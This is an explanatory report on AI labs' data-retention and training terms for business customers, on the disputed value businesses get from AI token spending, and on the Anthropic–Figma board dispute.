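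Anthropic dropped the rule in early September, less than three months after imposing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers hold the stored text in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. In its announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic wrote that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will." That statement contradicts what Tom's Hardware understood Karp to be alleging, though it doesn't mention him.

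In the meantime, eligible customers could have zero retention on the Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day retention rule still applies to everyone else and also covers Fable 5.2, which was released in November.

### Going through a cloud provider

Kahn thought most large companies had little to worry about, partly because they reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. That argument used to be strong for Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. According to InfoQ (2026), customers' text stayed inside Amazon's systems for every earlier Claude model on Bedrock, and Anthropic never saw it. Companies' lawyers and security staff had approved Bedrock on that basis.

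That changed with Fable 5, which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered only to customers who switched on the "provider data share" setting. AWS warned them that their data would leave its security boundary. Anthropic now says, however, that text customers send through Amazon or Google's equivalent service stays in that provider's cloud for the 30 days.

The two accounts may describe different dates. But where the text is stored doesn't determine who may read it. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to retain and review text from these models even when customers use them through a cloud provider, and nothing prevents it from doing so on Amazon's machines. A customer should ask Amazon who can read the text as well as where it is stored. On Microsoft's service, and on the version of Google's that Anthropic manages, Anthropic handles the data itself, so buying through the cloud provider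 gives less protection than the customer might think.

### The employee with a personal account

Consumer terms are much looser. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such terms, Anthropic may train on consumers' material unless they opt out in their settings. Even if they do, it may train on any feedback they send and on conversations it flags for safety review.

Claude Code is a good example of the contrast because people can use it with either kind of account. The table gives Anthropic's storage periods and its rules on training.

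| Claude Code account | How long Anthropic keeps the text | May Anthropic train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer, training allowed | Up to 5 years | Yes |
| Consumer, training refused | 30 days | Only feedback and flagged text |
| Business, standard terms | 30 days | Only with permission |
| Business, zero data retention | Not after the reply, unless flagged | Only with permission |

An engineer who pastes the company's secret pricing formula into a personal account may therefore hand it over for training legally, whatever contract the employer has signed. Anthropic removes identifying details from text it keeps for training, but removing the engineer's name wouldn't disguise the formula. If Karp's customers have lost any alpha to a lab, this seems a more likely route than a secret breach of contract. An employer can largely prevent this by giving staff a business account and blocking personal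 ones.

### How a secret could get into a model

A model doesn't learn from being used. It uses its weights and the prompt to assign each possible answer a probability, then picks from among the likely ones. This doesn't change the weights, so the next customer gets exactly the same model. A chatbot can remember what a user said ten minutes ago because the software resends the conversation as part of the prompt.

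Training is a separate process that somebody has to decide to run. In its simplest form, each step replaces the model's parameters θ with θ − η∇*L*(θ), where *L* is the penalty for giving the training examples a low probability, ∇*L* is the direction in which that penalty rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. For the planner's rule about saving stock for the bigger customer to reach a later Claude, the text containing it has to be among the training examples, which could happen in a few ways.

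The lab could train on its logs. Without permission, this would break the contract.

A customer can also give permission. Customers in Anthropic's Development Partner Program turn on a setting that lets Anthropic use their text for its products, including to train models. OpenAI likewise trains on business data only if the customer opts in. The danger is that a programmer might change the setting without asking whoever is responsible for protecting the company's secrets.

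Feedback is a less obvious way for the labs to get customers' data, since both may freely use what customers tell them about the service. The contracts do protect a correction that the planner types to the model during the work, the kind Nadella had warned that models learn from, because it is part of the next prompt. A complaint sent to the lab about a bad answer is feedback. If the planner explains in it why the nearest warehouse was the wrong choice, the standard terms don't make clear whether the lab may use that explanation freely or must protect it as customer data.

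Finally, a company can pay a lab to fine-tune a closed model on the company's own records. The company's knowledge then does sit in weights on the lab's machines. Anthropic counts the records as customer content, so it can't use them to train its general models. OpenAI keeps fine-tuning data until the customer deletes it. The fine-tuned model is a separate copy, and other customers don't get its weights.

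Even if a lab trained on a manufacturer's logs, it might not learn much. A rule that appears once in an enormous training set would probably have almost no effect on the model. The model would more easily learn something that thousands of prompts repeat, such as which part can replace another. Karp's fear is therefore more plausible for routine know-how than for a one-time secret like a planned merger, which is the kind of secret a leak would expose.

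Customers' text can leak even if a lab never trains on it. A thief, a dishonest employee or a misdirected file could expose stored text, and longer storage leaves more time for that to happen. Zero retention helps a lot against leaks, but it does little against a lab willing to lie about training, which could copy the text as it came in.

According to Kahn, both labs remove identifying details from usage data and study it to see how people use their models. The data comes from consumer accounts and businesses that buy access directly, but not from customers who go through cloud providers. A lab also knows from its bills how much each customer buys. That could help it decide which industry to enter, but wouldn't show how the manufacturer runs a warehouse.

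OpenAI's definition of these statistics includes one odd item, the schema. This is a template listing the fields to fill in, which the customer sends the lab when a program needs answers in a fixed form. OpenAI classifies it as "system data", along with billing information, rather than as customer content. A field name such as "days_late_customer_will_tolerate" reveals a little about how the company that wrote it thinks. Anthropic also stores schemas separately, for up to 24 hours after their last use, and warns hospitals not to put patients' details in them. Engineers can avoid this small gap by choosing generic field names.

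### Kahn's finding

Kahn found no evidence of the kind of theft Karp appeared to describe, and nothing that has come out since July contradicts this. No customer has shown that a lab's model reproduced the customer's secrets, and no former lab employee has described training on business logs.

Kahn overstated the labs' case when he wrote that their policies deny them direct access to business customers' prompts and answers. Both labs store text by default and allow staff to read some of it when a safety system raises a flag. They promise not to train on it, which is a narrower commitment than having no access. Kahn also made an exception for design partners, customers that test a lab's unreleased products and show the lab far more of how they work. That exception has more to do with competition than with training.

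### Fish and the consultant's notebook

*Alex Karp was right* (Fish, 2026), published on 26 August, makes the most specific argument that the contracts leave a gap, based on Fish's own reading of them. Adam Fish runs Ditto, whose customers include the American military and whose software keeps applications running without a cloud connection, so he gains if companies become nervous about sending data to someone else's machines. He had also just moved Ditto off Anthropic because of the Pentagon's supply-chain designation.

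His argument concerns reasoning tokens, which a model generates before its answer. The contracts protect "Input", which the customer sends, and "Output", which the customer gets back. Fish compares the model to a consultant who receives a confidential forecast, fills a notebook with calculations, hands over a one-sentence answer and keeps the notebook, which the customer paid for but never sees. If reasoning tokens are neither Input nor Output, the promise not to train doesn't cover them, and the lab could learn from them without breaking that promise.

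Whether that is right depends on the exact wording. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement defines Output as "output from the Services based on the Input", and Fish quoted the same promise not to train in August 2026. His paraphrase, "what comes back", makes the notebook look more clearly excluded than the original wording does. The model generates reasoning tokens from the customer's prompt, so in plain English they are output.

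OpenAI's own engineers treat reasoning tokens as output. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers pay for them as output tokens, and the usage report counts them that way. In one example, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. Customers can also request an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which arrives in the part of the response labeled "output". OpenAI's lawyers could reply that a programming guide doesn't define the terms of a contract. They could add that the contract describes customers who "receive Output", and that nobody outside OpenAI receives the reasoning in readable form.

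Fish has a slightly better case against Anthropic, although he spent less time on it. Anthropic defines Outputs as "responses generated by the Services to Inputs". In its technical documentation, Anthropic calls the model's thinking "still generated content" but "separated from the canonical response". A lawyer could quote that to argue that thinking isn't a response.

But Fish left out the confidentiality clauses, which close most of the gap. Both contracts protect any business information that the other side should recognize as confidential, including customer content. A lab may use such information only to carry out the contract or exercise its rights under it. If the notebook contains the customer's sales forecast, the forecast is still confidential, as it would be in a human consultant's notebook. Fish apparently assumes that the consultant's contract has no confidentiality clause, which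 would be unusual.

That leaves conclusions the model generated, such as a headcount budget that isn't in the forecast. The customer never disclosed those to the lab. Both contracts exempt information the lab develops independently, but only if it doesn't use the customer's secrets, and a budget calculated from the customer's forecast fails that test. An arbitrator would probably side with the customer, but the labs could settle the question themselves. Fish asked Altman and Amodei to do so "in a sentence each", and it is hard to see a good reason to refuse.

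He also wrote that zero data retention doesn't guarantee that a lab discards the reasoning. This looks wrong for Anthropic, which lists thinking among the features that its zero-retention arrangements fully cover. OpenAI's setup also makes long-term storage less likely than Fish suggests. OpenAI isn't supposed to store anything for these customers, so it has them hold the encrypted reasoning and send it back with the next request, while OpenAI keeps the encryption key.

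Anthropic acknowledges that its models' thinking "can contain private information", and it lets only the account that created a block of thinking, or a linked account, use that block again. This restriction protects customers whose transcripts leak. It also helps Anthropic, which wants to stop rivals from harvesting its models' reasoning.

### What distillation proves

Fish's best evidence that the notebook is valuable comes from the labs' complaints about being copied through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. The developer never sees the strong model's weights, but the weaker model gains some of the strong model's ability from those answers.

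Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese developers, generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to help train their own models. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that an American official called it the main reason Chinese models had caught up, whereas two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. (Some of the cheap open models that American companies were adopting in July came from the same developers, so the labs may have been losing customers to models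 that had learned from their own.)

Distillation isn't itself illegal, but both labs forbid it in their contracts. OpenAI assigns ownership of output to the customer but bars the customer from using it to develop competing models, with narrow exceptions such as software that sorts documents. Anthropic has a similar ban.

The labs can't argue that logs of prompts and answers are worthless for training, because they have told the government and the public the opposite. If 16 million exchanges can transfer some of Claude's ability to another model, a model could presumably learn a good deal about how companies work from a lab's much larger store of business logs, and to that extent Karp's theory is technically sound.

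That doesn't mean the labs are doing it. Distillation also moves knowledge the other way, from the model to its user, and a distiller can choose questions that draw out what the model knows. The manufacturer's alpha is mostly in its prompts and its planners' corrections, scattered among routine requests. The planner in the earlier example produces 12,500 records a year, so 16 million exchanges would take 1,280 years. A lab would need far fewer to learn one company's warehouse rules, but it would have to search for them, and it's not clear why Anthropic would do that to learn about one manufacturer.

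### What a customer can check

Anthropic could count those 16 million exchanges because it had the logs. A customer who suspects a lab of training on its data cannot see the lab's training sets and has to rely on indirect evidence.

To test whether a lab trains on its prompts, the manufacturer could invent a part number and a fictional substitute for it, then mention both in thousands of otherwise genuine prompts. If a later model names the substitute when someone asks about the part from an unrelated account, the manufacturer has strong evidence that its text was in the training data. If the model doesn't name it, that proves very little, because the lab might have filtered out the invented numbers, or the model might have learned the company's general habits without being able to reproduce a detail.

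OpenAI gives customers its latest independent audit reports on request, once a year, and requires them to keep the reports confidential. The auditors examined whether OpenAI's security controls were well designed and worked. That is useful evidence about leaks, but a company with excellent security can still train on its customers' data. Anthropic's records of staff access have the same limitation, because they show who opened a conversation and not what went into a training run.

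The labs' new systems store data under the customer's own keys. This is better than a promise about storage, because the customer can see its own logs and revoke access. But the customer still can't confirm that no second copy exists, because the text has to pass through the lab's machines in readable form.

Courts can examine more than customers can, and they can override promises to delete data. Both labs may keep data when the law requires it. In May 2025, in the New York Times' copyright case, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, though no customer had done anything wrong or had any say in the order. It covered ordinary business traffic through OpenAI's API, although OpenAI said it didn't affect API customers with zero data retention.

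A customer that caught a lab taking its data might not recover much under the standard terms. Anthropic excludes claims for lost profits and limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows. A manufacturer that spends $500,000 a year on Claude and loses know-how worth $20 million could claim at most $500,000, unless it had negotiated better terms. OpenAI allows claims for lost profits after a breach of confidentiality, but it also caps the total at a year's fees, except in cases such as gross negligence or willful misconduct. Secretly training on a customer's data would presumably count as willful, but an accidental leak might not.

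Both contracts also send most disputes to arbitration and rule out class actions. A customer can still ask a court to stop the misuse, but a claim for damages would normally go to a single arbitrator in private, so if a lab paid a customer for taking its alpha, Karp's other customers might never hear about it.

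## Do businesses get value for the tokens they buy?

The customers Karp quoted on CNBC also complained that the tokens they pay for create no value. A business that says this could mean that the tokens do nothing for it, that they help but cost more than they bring in, or that nobody there has worked out what they bring in. The evidence from 2026 offers little support for the first claim and more for the second, and a great many companies can't tell whether AI pays for itself.

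### No value at all

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a report for the consultancy McKinsey, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June, a few weeks before Karp's interview. Of those who use AI in their own work, 80% said it had made them more productive and about half said it helped them make better decisions. This is weak evidence, because people can feel faster without being faster, but such answers would be unlikely if AI did nothing for them.

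However, only 37% of respondents credited AI with any of their organization's operating profit. That share was about the same as in 2025, although more organizations were now using AI widely. Only 6% both credited it with at least 5% of operating profit and called its effect significant.

Some of the other 63% still benefited, since even respondents who saw no effect on company-wide profit reported gains in particular departments. Among respondents whose organizations used AI in their supply chains, 41% said it had cut costs there over the past year. The figure was 38% for service operations and 33% for software engineering.

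Saved time doesn't turn into profit by itself. If AI saves our planner with the late truck an hour a day, the manufacturer earns no more until the planner spends that hour on something useful or it needs fewer planners. Nearly three-quarters of the 6% had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of everyone else. They were also more likely to have software that organizes scattered data into objects, properties and links, much like Palantir's ontology.

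That supports the milder view Karp gave as his own, that a model is worth a lot with the right software around it. But the 6% is 92 people, and well-run companies may be better at both organizing data and making money. McKinsey also sells advice on redesigning work.

A much narrower survey, by the research firm Gartner (2026), had bleaker results. In November and December 2025, Gartner asked 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations, who run a company's servers, networks and help desks, how their AI projects had gone. Only 28% of the uses fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, and 20% failed outright. About half fell somewhere in between, so a project outside the 28% wasn't necessarily worthless. The survey covered only IT operations, so it can't tell us much about insurance claims or software development.

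The managers' explanations support Karp's case better than the 28% does. Many who had seen a failure said they had expected too much too soon, assuming AI would automate complex tasks immediately. This fits his charge that AI was oversold. Failures were most common where AI was supposed to repair systems on its own or manage whole workflows, while successes were most common in IT service management, such as handling support requests. Gartner concluded that returns depended on fitting AI into the company's existing work, not on how sophisticated the model was.

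Some tokens created no value because employees used them only for show. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) recounted in *TokenBudgeting*, for SemiAnalysis, that a Meta employee built a dashboard ranking the company's 250 heaviest token users. Employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by having agents do research for hours just to use tokens. Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, though nobody knows how many of those were for show. This is a clear case of tokenmaxxing, and Meta is mostly to blame because it encouraged the practice.

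### Costing more than they bring in

The most direct evidence that AI can lose money comes from customer service. Gartner analyzed 432 uses of AI in that field, according to CX Dive. About a quarter produced a positive return, another quarter produced a negative one, and 11% broke even. Managers didn't know the return on the remaining 42%. Excluding those, roughly 41% made money, 41% lost money and 18% broke even.

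Companies often buy AI to save money, but the expected savings on staff often don't appear, which partly explains the losses. About as many customer service departments had added employees as had cut them, and some needed new specialists to manage the AI. The losses therefore include much more than spending on tokens, and cheaper tokens alone wouldn't turn all of them into gains. More than three-quarters of the managers still planned to spend more in 2026.

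Companies have started rationing AI coding tools. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months and by June had limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). In a post of the same title, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found the overrun unsurprising, since Uber would have set its budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. If so, the overrun reflects a poor forecast and doesn't show that the tools were a bad purchase.

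A company would also be unlikely to allow $18,000 a year per tool for a product with no value. The limit makes more sense if the value of tokens falls as an engineer uses more of them. The first $300 in a month may save days of work, while the last $300 may pay for a fifth attempt at something that was already good enough. The company can then get good value on average but poor value from the last dollars it spends, and a cap limits that low-value spending.

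Huang and colleagues talked to more than 50 companies in June about how they manage AI spending. Most had a hard cap, but the amounts varied. A large aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month per employee, which some heavy users spent in four days. A big drug company allowed $500, and Workday and Stripe allowed about $2,000. A travel technology company, which spent a little under $10 million a year on AI for 1,500 employees, had changed its default model from Claude Opus to the cheaper Sonnet.

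One large American airline seems to have the best method. It pays for tokens out of each project's budget, which depends on the revenue it expects from the project, so teams have to consider whether the tokens are worth more than, say, another contractor. A flat cap of $250 doesn't make teams compare the options, and it blocks valuable uses as easily as silly ones.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the well-known overruns came from poor incentives and lax oversight, and that companies had plenty of worthwhile uses for tokens. They sell forecasts of the AI business to investors, and they found some of the companies they studied at a conference held by the data company Databricks, where AI enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. Their examples of large gains are anecdotes, such as an Amazon recruiter who said AI had halved a hiring process that used to take six to nine months.

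McKinsey's survey of a wider group found a similar pattern. About 20% of respondents said operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI, and 60% expected their organization to invest more in it over the next year. The respondents who credited AI with the largest share of profit were about three times as likely as others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents. Companies can evidently worry about the cost of AI because they find it useful enough to buy a lot of it.

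### Value nobody has measured

In August, Gartner (2026) reported that most chief supply chain officers were unclear about the returns on their AI investments, based on a survey of 135 senior supply chain leaders between January and April. McKinsey's respondents, however, reported cost savings from AI most often in supply chains. Both findings can be right, because it is easier to say that costs have fallen than to calculate a return, which also requires knowing what the company spent and what would have happened without AI.

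Many companies don't know how much they spend on AI. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organizations with revenue of at least $50 million and found that about 11% didn't know what their department had spent on AI in 2025. Meanwhile, 85% of department heads planned to spend more in 2026. TechInformed reports that the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 204 leaders of American organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue, and only 26% said they had a full, real-time view of AI's running costs.

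The savings are even harder to measure. Suppose late deliveries at the manufacturer fall by 10% in the year after it adopts AIP. The cause may have been better weather or a better trucking firm. To find out whether the AI helped, the company could randomly assign half of its delays to planners who use it and half to planners who don't, then compare the results after a few months. Most companies have no such comparison, so their executives have to rely on impressions. The same executive could therefore sincerely tell McKinsey that AI is useful and tell Karp that it has produced nothing.

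*Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) shows how hard it is to measure the value companies get from AI using outside data. Ara Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software and can see what its customers buy. Economists at Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs combined Ramp's spending data with Revelio's workforce records to study more than 21,000 American companies, and found that those adopting AI increased employment by 10%. AI could have made these companies more successful, or companies that were already growing could have had more money to spend on it.

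### What customers do

As a group, the customers Karp described as livid in July bought more from Anthropic that summer than ever before. The company's revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to preliminary figures reported by Fortune (2026). It reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but the company returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), which drew on the company's filing for a share listing. Growth also slowed, with revenue rising by about $5.5 billion in the third quarter after rising by about $6.8 billion in the second.

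More businesses were also paying for AI, according to Ramp's monthly index. In April, 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). By October, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for some kind of AI (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026).

According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the index counts a company as an adopter if it paid anything for AI during the month. A firm with one cheap subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. The index covers more than 85,000 American businesses, but all of them are Ramp customers, who Huang and colleagues noted are keener on technology than most.

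In Ramp's spending data, the median business spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee. That top 1% accounts for 80% of the money going to OpenAI and Anthropic. At the median rate, a company with 1,000 employees would pay about $196,000 a year, probably less than it pays for office cleaning. A typical business in these figures spends too little on AI to be livid about the bill, although Karp spoke of "every single enterprise in this country".

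Anthropic's growth depends on so few buyers that it is weaker proof of value than the company's total revenue suggests. Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Many of the heaviest spenders are technology, finance and technical services firms backed by venture capital, which can spend investors' money on tokens for years before anyone finds out whether the tokens earned it back. But Sacra also put Anthropic's net revenue retention at around 900%, which normally means that existing customers were paying about nine times as much as a year earlier. Companies may try a product before they know whether it works, but they are less likely to increase their spending ninefold on one that hasn't helped them.

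Most of this use still seems to come from people rather than unattended agents. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use holds steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, much like their other card spending. Unattended agents would presumably keep running at weekends. So employees are mostly choosing to use the tokens, which suggests they find them helpful, although their employers pay for them.

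### Whom Karp hears from

The complaints Karp describes may be real, but companies that come to Palantir for help with AI are more likely than others to have been disappointed when they used AI without Palantir.

The effect can be large. For example, if 200 of 1,000 big companies are unhappy with what they get from the labs, and Palantir signs up 10% of those and 2% of the rest, it will have 20 customers who are unhappy with the labs and 16 who are not. Karp could then truthfully report that most of his customers are unhappy with the labs, although four out of five big companies are not. The signing rates are invented, but any difference between them would create a bias. Executives who have spent a lot on Palantir's software also have a reason to believe that the labs' models were not enough without it, which is a second source of bias.

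On the other hand, Karp meets people who are mostly missing from Ramp's data. The heavy spenders on Ramp are largely startups and technical firms whose engineers can make a model useful themselves. Hospitals and old manufacturers have more trouble doing that, and they make up more of Palantir's business. In Ramp's October data, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. If the labs' products work best for programmers, that would help explain how a hospital executive can report "no value" while Anthropic earns record revenue.

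### Why bills rise while tokens get cheaper

The price of AI has been falling rapidly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another model did it for 0.04 cents.

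Roodman and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, warned that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. A company also has to pay for failed attempts and for employees to check the results, and the 47% quarterly decline doesn't apply to those employees' wages. One reader, Nils Lehr, added that if the labs sell at a loss, part of the decline comes from investors' subsidies rather than better technology. That is close to Karp's claim that customers refuse to pay the true cost.

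The prices businesses pay have fallen more slowly. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the average price of a million tokens fell 41% in about half a year, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 around September. If that continued for a full year, the price would fall roughly threefold. The gap between threefold and 13-fold is mostly due to what customers choose. Roodman and Bye hold the quality of the answer fixed, but a company that could get last year's quality for a thirteenth of the price often buys this year's best model instead. In October, the labs' top models still accounted for 69.5% of spending in Ramp's data.

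A company's bill is the price per token times the number of tokens it uses. If the price falls by 41% but the company uses 3.4 times as many tokens, the bill still doubles. An agent can easily use dozens of times as many tokens as a single question, as the example in the first section showed. Michael Chui of McKinsey said that companies' token use had risen faster than the price had fallen.

By October the two were closer to balance. Among Ramp's customers, spending on tokens grew by only 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic that month, while the average price dropped another 21% in about a month. In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, Kharazian (2026) thought cheaper models would threaten both labs' revenue growth. The price drop came from ordinary competition, and it helps angry customers more than Karp's television interview does.

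### The move to cheaper models

Axios treated the switch to cheap Chinese models as the trend behind Karp's complaint and named companies that had switched. Ramp's figures suggest that few others had done so by late summer. Ramp estimated from payments to routing services that 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI used open-weight models. It thought the true share was probably lower, since these services also sell closed models.

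It could also be higher, because a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines pays nobody for the tokens and wouldn't appear in the count. The figure is also a share of companies, and those that do switch may use a lot of tokens. Vercel reported that open models handled 29% of the traffic through its gateway, which could come from a small number of heavy users.

Most businesses that wanted to save money picked a cheaper model from the same lab. Ramp found that models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet accounted for the growth in token use. Businesses that had made standard models the default for everyone told Ramp that these still worked very well.

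### "Why are they charging for tokens?"

Karp argued that labs with a valuable product would ask for a share of the gain. An example with made-up prices shows why that doesn't follow.

A hypothetical insurer handles a million claims a year. For each one, a model reads 20,000 tokens of documents at $5 per million and writes a 2,000-token assessment at $25 per million. The input costs 10 cents and the output 5 cents, so the annual bill is $150,000. If the model saves the insurer $2 of work on each claim, it saves $2 million in total. A lab that took 30% of that saving, as Karp proposed in his billion-dollar example, would collect $600,000.

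Now suppose the insurer uses an agent that checks each claim in many steps and needs 50 times as many tokens, but saves the same $2.

| | Cost if paid by token | Cost at 30% of the saving | Insurer's gain, paying by token | Insurer's gain, paying a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single assessment | $150,000 | $600,000 | $1.85 million | $1.4 million |
| Agent with 50 times the tokens | $7.5 million | $600,000 | −$5.5 million | $1.4 million |

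In the first case, the model is very valuable, and the insurer is still better off paying by the token. The lab would prefer the $600,000 but would struggle to get it while a competitor offers the same work for $150,000. Prices in a competitive market depend heavily on the cost of supply, so we can infer little from a low price about how much the buyer gains. Karp's argument works only for a seller with no close rivals.

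Karp's customers may have the second case in mind. The agent saves $2 a claim but costs $7.50 a claim to run, and an executive looking at the resulting $5.5 million loss could fairly say the tokens provided no value. The insurer would break even at about 13 times the original number of tokens. Above four times, it would do better to pay a 30% share of the savings.

The loss may not last. If the price of the same performance fell 13-fold in a year, the agent's bill would drop to about $577,000 and the insurer would gain $1.4 million. Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old. Even at that rate, the bill would drop to about $1.6 million, leaving a small profit. A company that rightly gives up on an agent could therefore have good reason to buy it a year later.

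### Paying for results

Kahn's electricity comparison explains why suppliers usually charge for a general-purpose technology by the unit. Kahn added that Microsoft doesn't take a percentage of a deal that PowerPoint slides helped to close. A supplier can't track everything customers do with its tool, and customers wouldn't want it to.

The comparison is imperfect because a power company doesn't design its customers' appliances, whereas a lab designs the model, which largely determines how many reasoning tokens the customer pays for. Kharazian listed misaligned incentives among his reasons for pessimism about Anthropic, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, the company earns more when customers run its costlier models. Competition limits this because customers can switch to a model that uses fewer tokens, but only if they notice the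 waste.

Outcome-based pricing would deal with that problem. If the insurer paid a lab $600,000 however many tokens it used, the lab would have a good reason to avoid the agent in the second row. The lab would also bear the loss if the project failed, and Gartner's customer service figures suggest that many projects fail. That protection would be worth paying extra for if a hospital can't judge in advance whether a model will work.

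Paying by result only works if both sides can agree on the result. The managers who didn't know the value of 42% of their customer service uses couldn't calculate a 30% share of that value. When the result is easy to count, a seller may focus on raising the count. For example, a lab paid for each customer query handled without a human could make more money by making humans hard to reach. Julie Geller, of the research firm Info-Tech, told CX Dive that companies already mistake a delayed call to a human agent for a solved problem.

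Kahn also noticed that Karp's two complaints conflict. To charge the insurer for results, a lab would have to learn which claims the insurer paid, which ones customers disputed and what each used to cost. That would reveal far more of the insurer's alpha than its prompts do. According to Kahn, companies that hand over whole tasks usually choose ones they don't consider central to their business, so companies would be least willing to accept the arrangement Karp recommended where the most money is at stake.

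Some consulting firms have begun to charge for AI work this way, and Kahn wrote that Palantir does too. The public figures for Palantir's contracts look more conventional. Customers told Bratton they were billed tens of millions of dollars a year, and the NHS agreed to a contract worth up to £330 million. Palantir may well set such prices by estimating what its software will be worth to the customer, which would loosely fit Kahn's description. That still differs from the offer Karp made on television, because a capped price doesn't give Palantir 30% of whatever the NHS saves.

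## Why Fortune thought Palantir, unlike most firms, has reason to fear the labs

In one version of Karp's accusation, a lab sees what its customer sells and starts selling it too, without stealing anything. Kahn thought this fear was nonsense for companies like Boeing or the corn processor Archer-Daniels-Midland. A customer that sells software is in a weaker position, because the labs make software too.

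In a heading, Kahn counted Palantir among the few companies with reason to worry, but he then mostly discussed Figma, Cursor and drug makers. His only argument specific to Palantir was about its share price. Whether he was right depends on what happened to those companies, and on two businesses the labs set up in May 2026 to do work much like Palantir's.

### What a design partner gives away

According to Kahn, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have design partners testing their unreleased products in various industries. Suppose the manufacturer with the late truck became one. It already sends the lab prompts, which the lab has promised not to train on. Now its head of logistics might also join a weekly call with the lab's product team to explain why the tool keeps choosing the wrong warehouse and how much the planners would pay for a fix. The lab can use this feedback to improve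 the product, and the manufacturer's competitors can then buy the improved version.

That may be a fair trade for a manufacturer, which gets a better tool sooner and still makes its money from selling goods. A software company on the same call would be describing its own product to someone who could build it.

### Figma

Kahn found only one case, that of Figma, where a lab may have used a partner's access to build a competing product. Figma makes software that teams use to design apps and websites together in a web browser.

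Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram and a senior product executive at Anthropic, resigned from Figma's board on 14 April 2026. Three days later Anthropic launched Claude Design, which turns a written description into prototypes, slides and other visual work. Krieger co-led the team that developed it, according to *How A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma Feud* (Konrad, 2026). He was therefore still a Figma director while his team was finishing a product that competed with Figma's.

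At a private event the following Monday, a fellow director asked Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, about Anthropic. Field praised Krieger, but said of the company: "They were not consistently candid in their communications." (OpenAI's board had used nearly the same words about Altman when it fired him in 2023, so Field probably chose them with care.)

Accounts of what happened before the launch are less certain. Kahn, citing The Information, wrote that Anthropic had been developing the tool with Figma and its competitor Canva. By his account, Figma pulled out after discovering that the tool competed with its features much more directly than it believed Anthropic had disclosed. Kahn linked Krieger's resignation to the same discovery. But Figma stated in its regulatory filing that he was not leaving over any disagreement, as Anochie (2026) noted in *Mike Krieger Exits Figma Board as Anthropic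 Targets the Canvas*. Both accounts can be true if he left because of a conflict of interest.

Anthropic designer Nate Parrott later gave a more innocent history of the product in *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it* (Parrott, 2026). He wrote that it grew out of a side project he began after the autumn of 2025, when he could no longer keep up with engineers who were using AI to write code. Colleagues adopted his prototype, and Anthropic's Labs team staffed it after using it to make slides at an offsite. If his account is right, the idea didn't come from Figma's boardroom. But he didn't mention Figma, and his account doesn't settle what the Labs team knew of Figma's plans or when Anthropic should have warned its partner.

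Field complained about a lack of candor, not about stolen data. A director typically sees a company's plans and finances, and a competitor could learn more from those than from a great many prompts. The obvious precaution is to keep suppliers' executives off the board, which costs much less than buying Palantir's ontology software.

The commercial damage is hard to measure. Figma's shares fell to new lows for the year around the launch, and the activist investor Findell Capital demanded a review of the board's ties to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Figma bets on human judgment at Config 2026*. But Figma's revenue had recently grown by 46%, and investors had also expected AI to hurt the company for other reasons. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Figma CEO Dylan Field About Design and AI*, recorded in June, Field was asked whether he felt betrayed and said, "It's complicated." He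 compared Anthropic's run of new products to an earlier one at OpenAI, which had since pulled back from some of its own.

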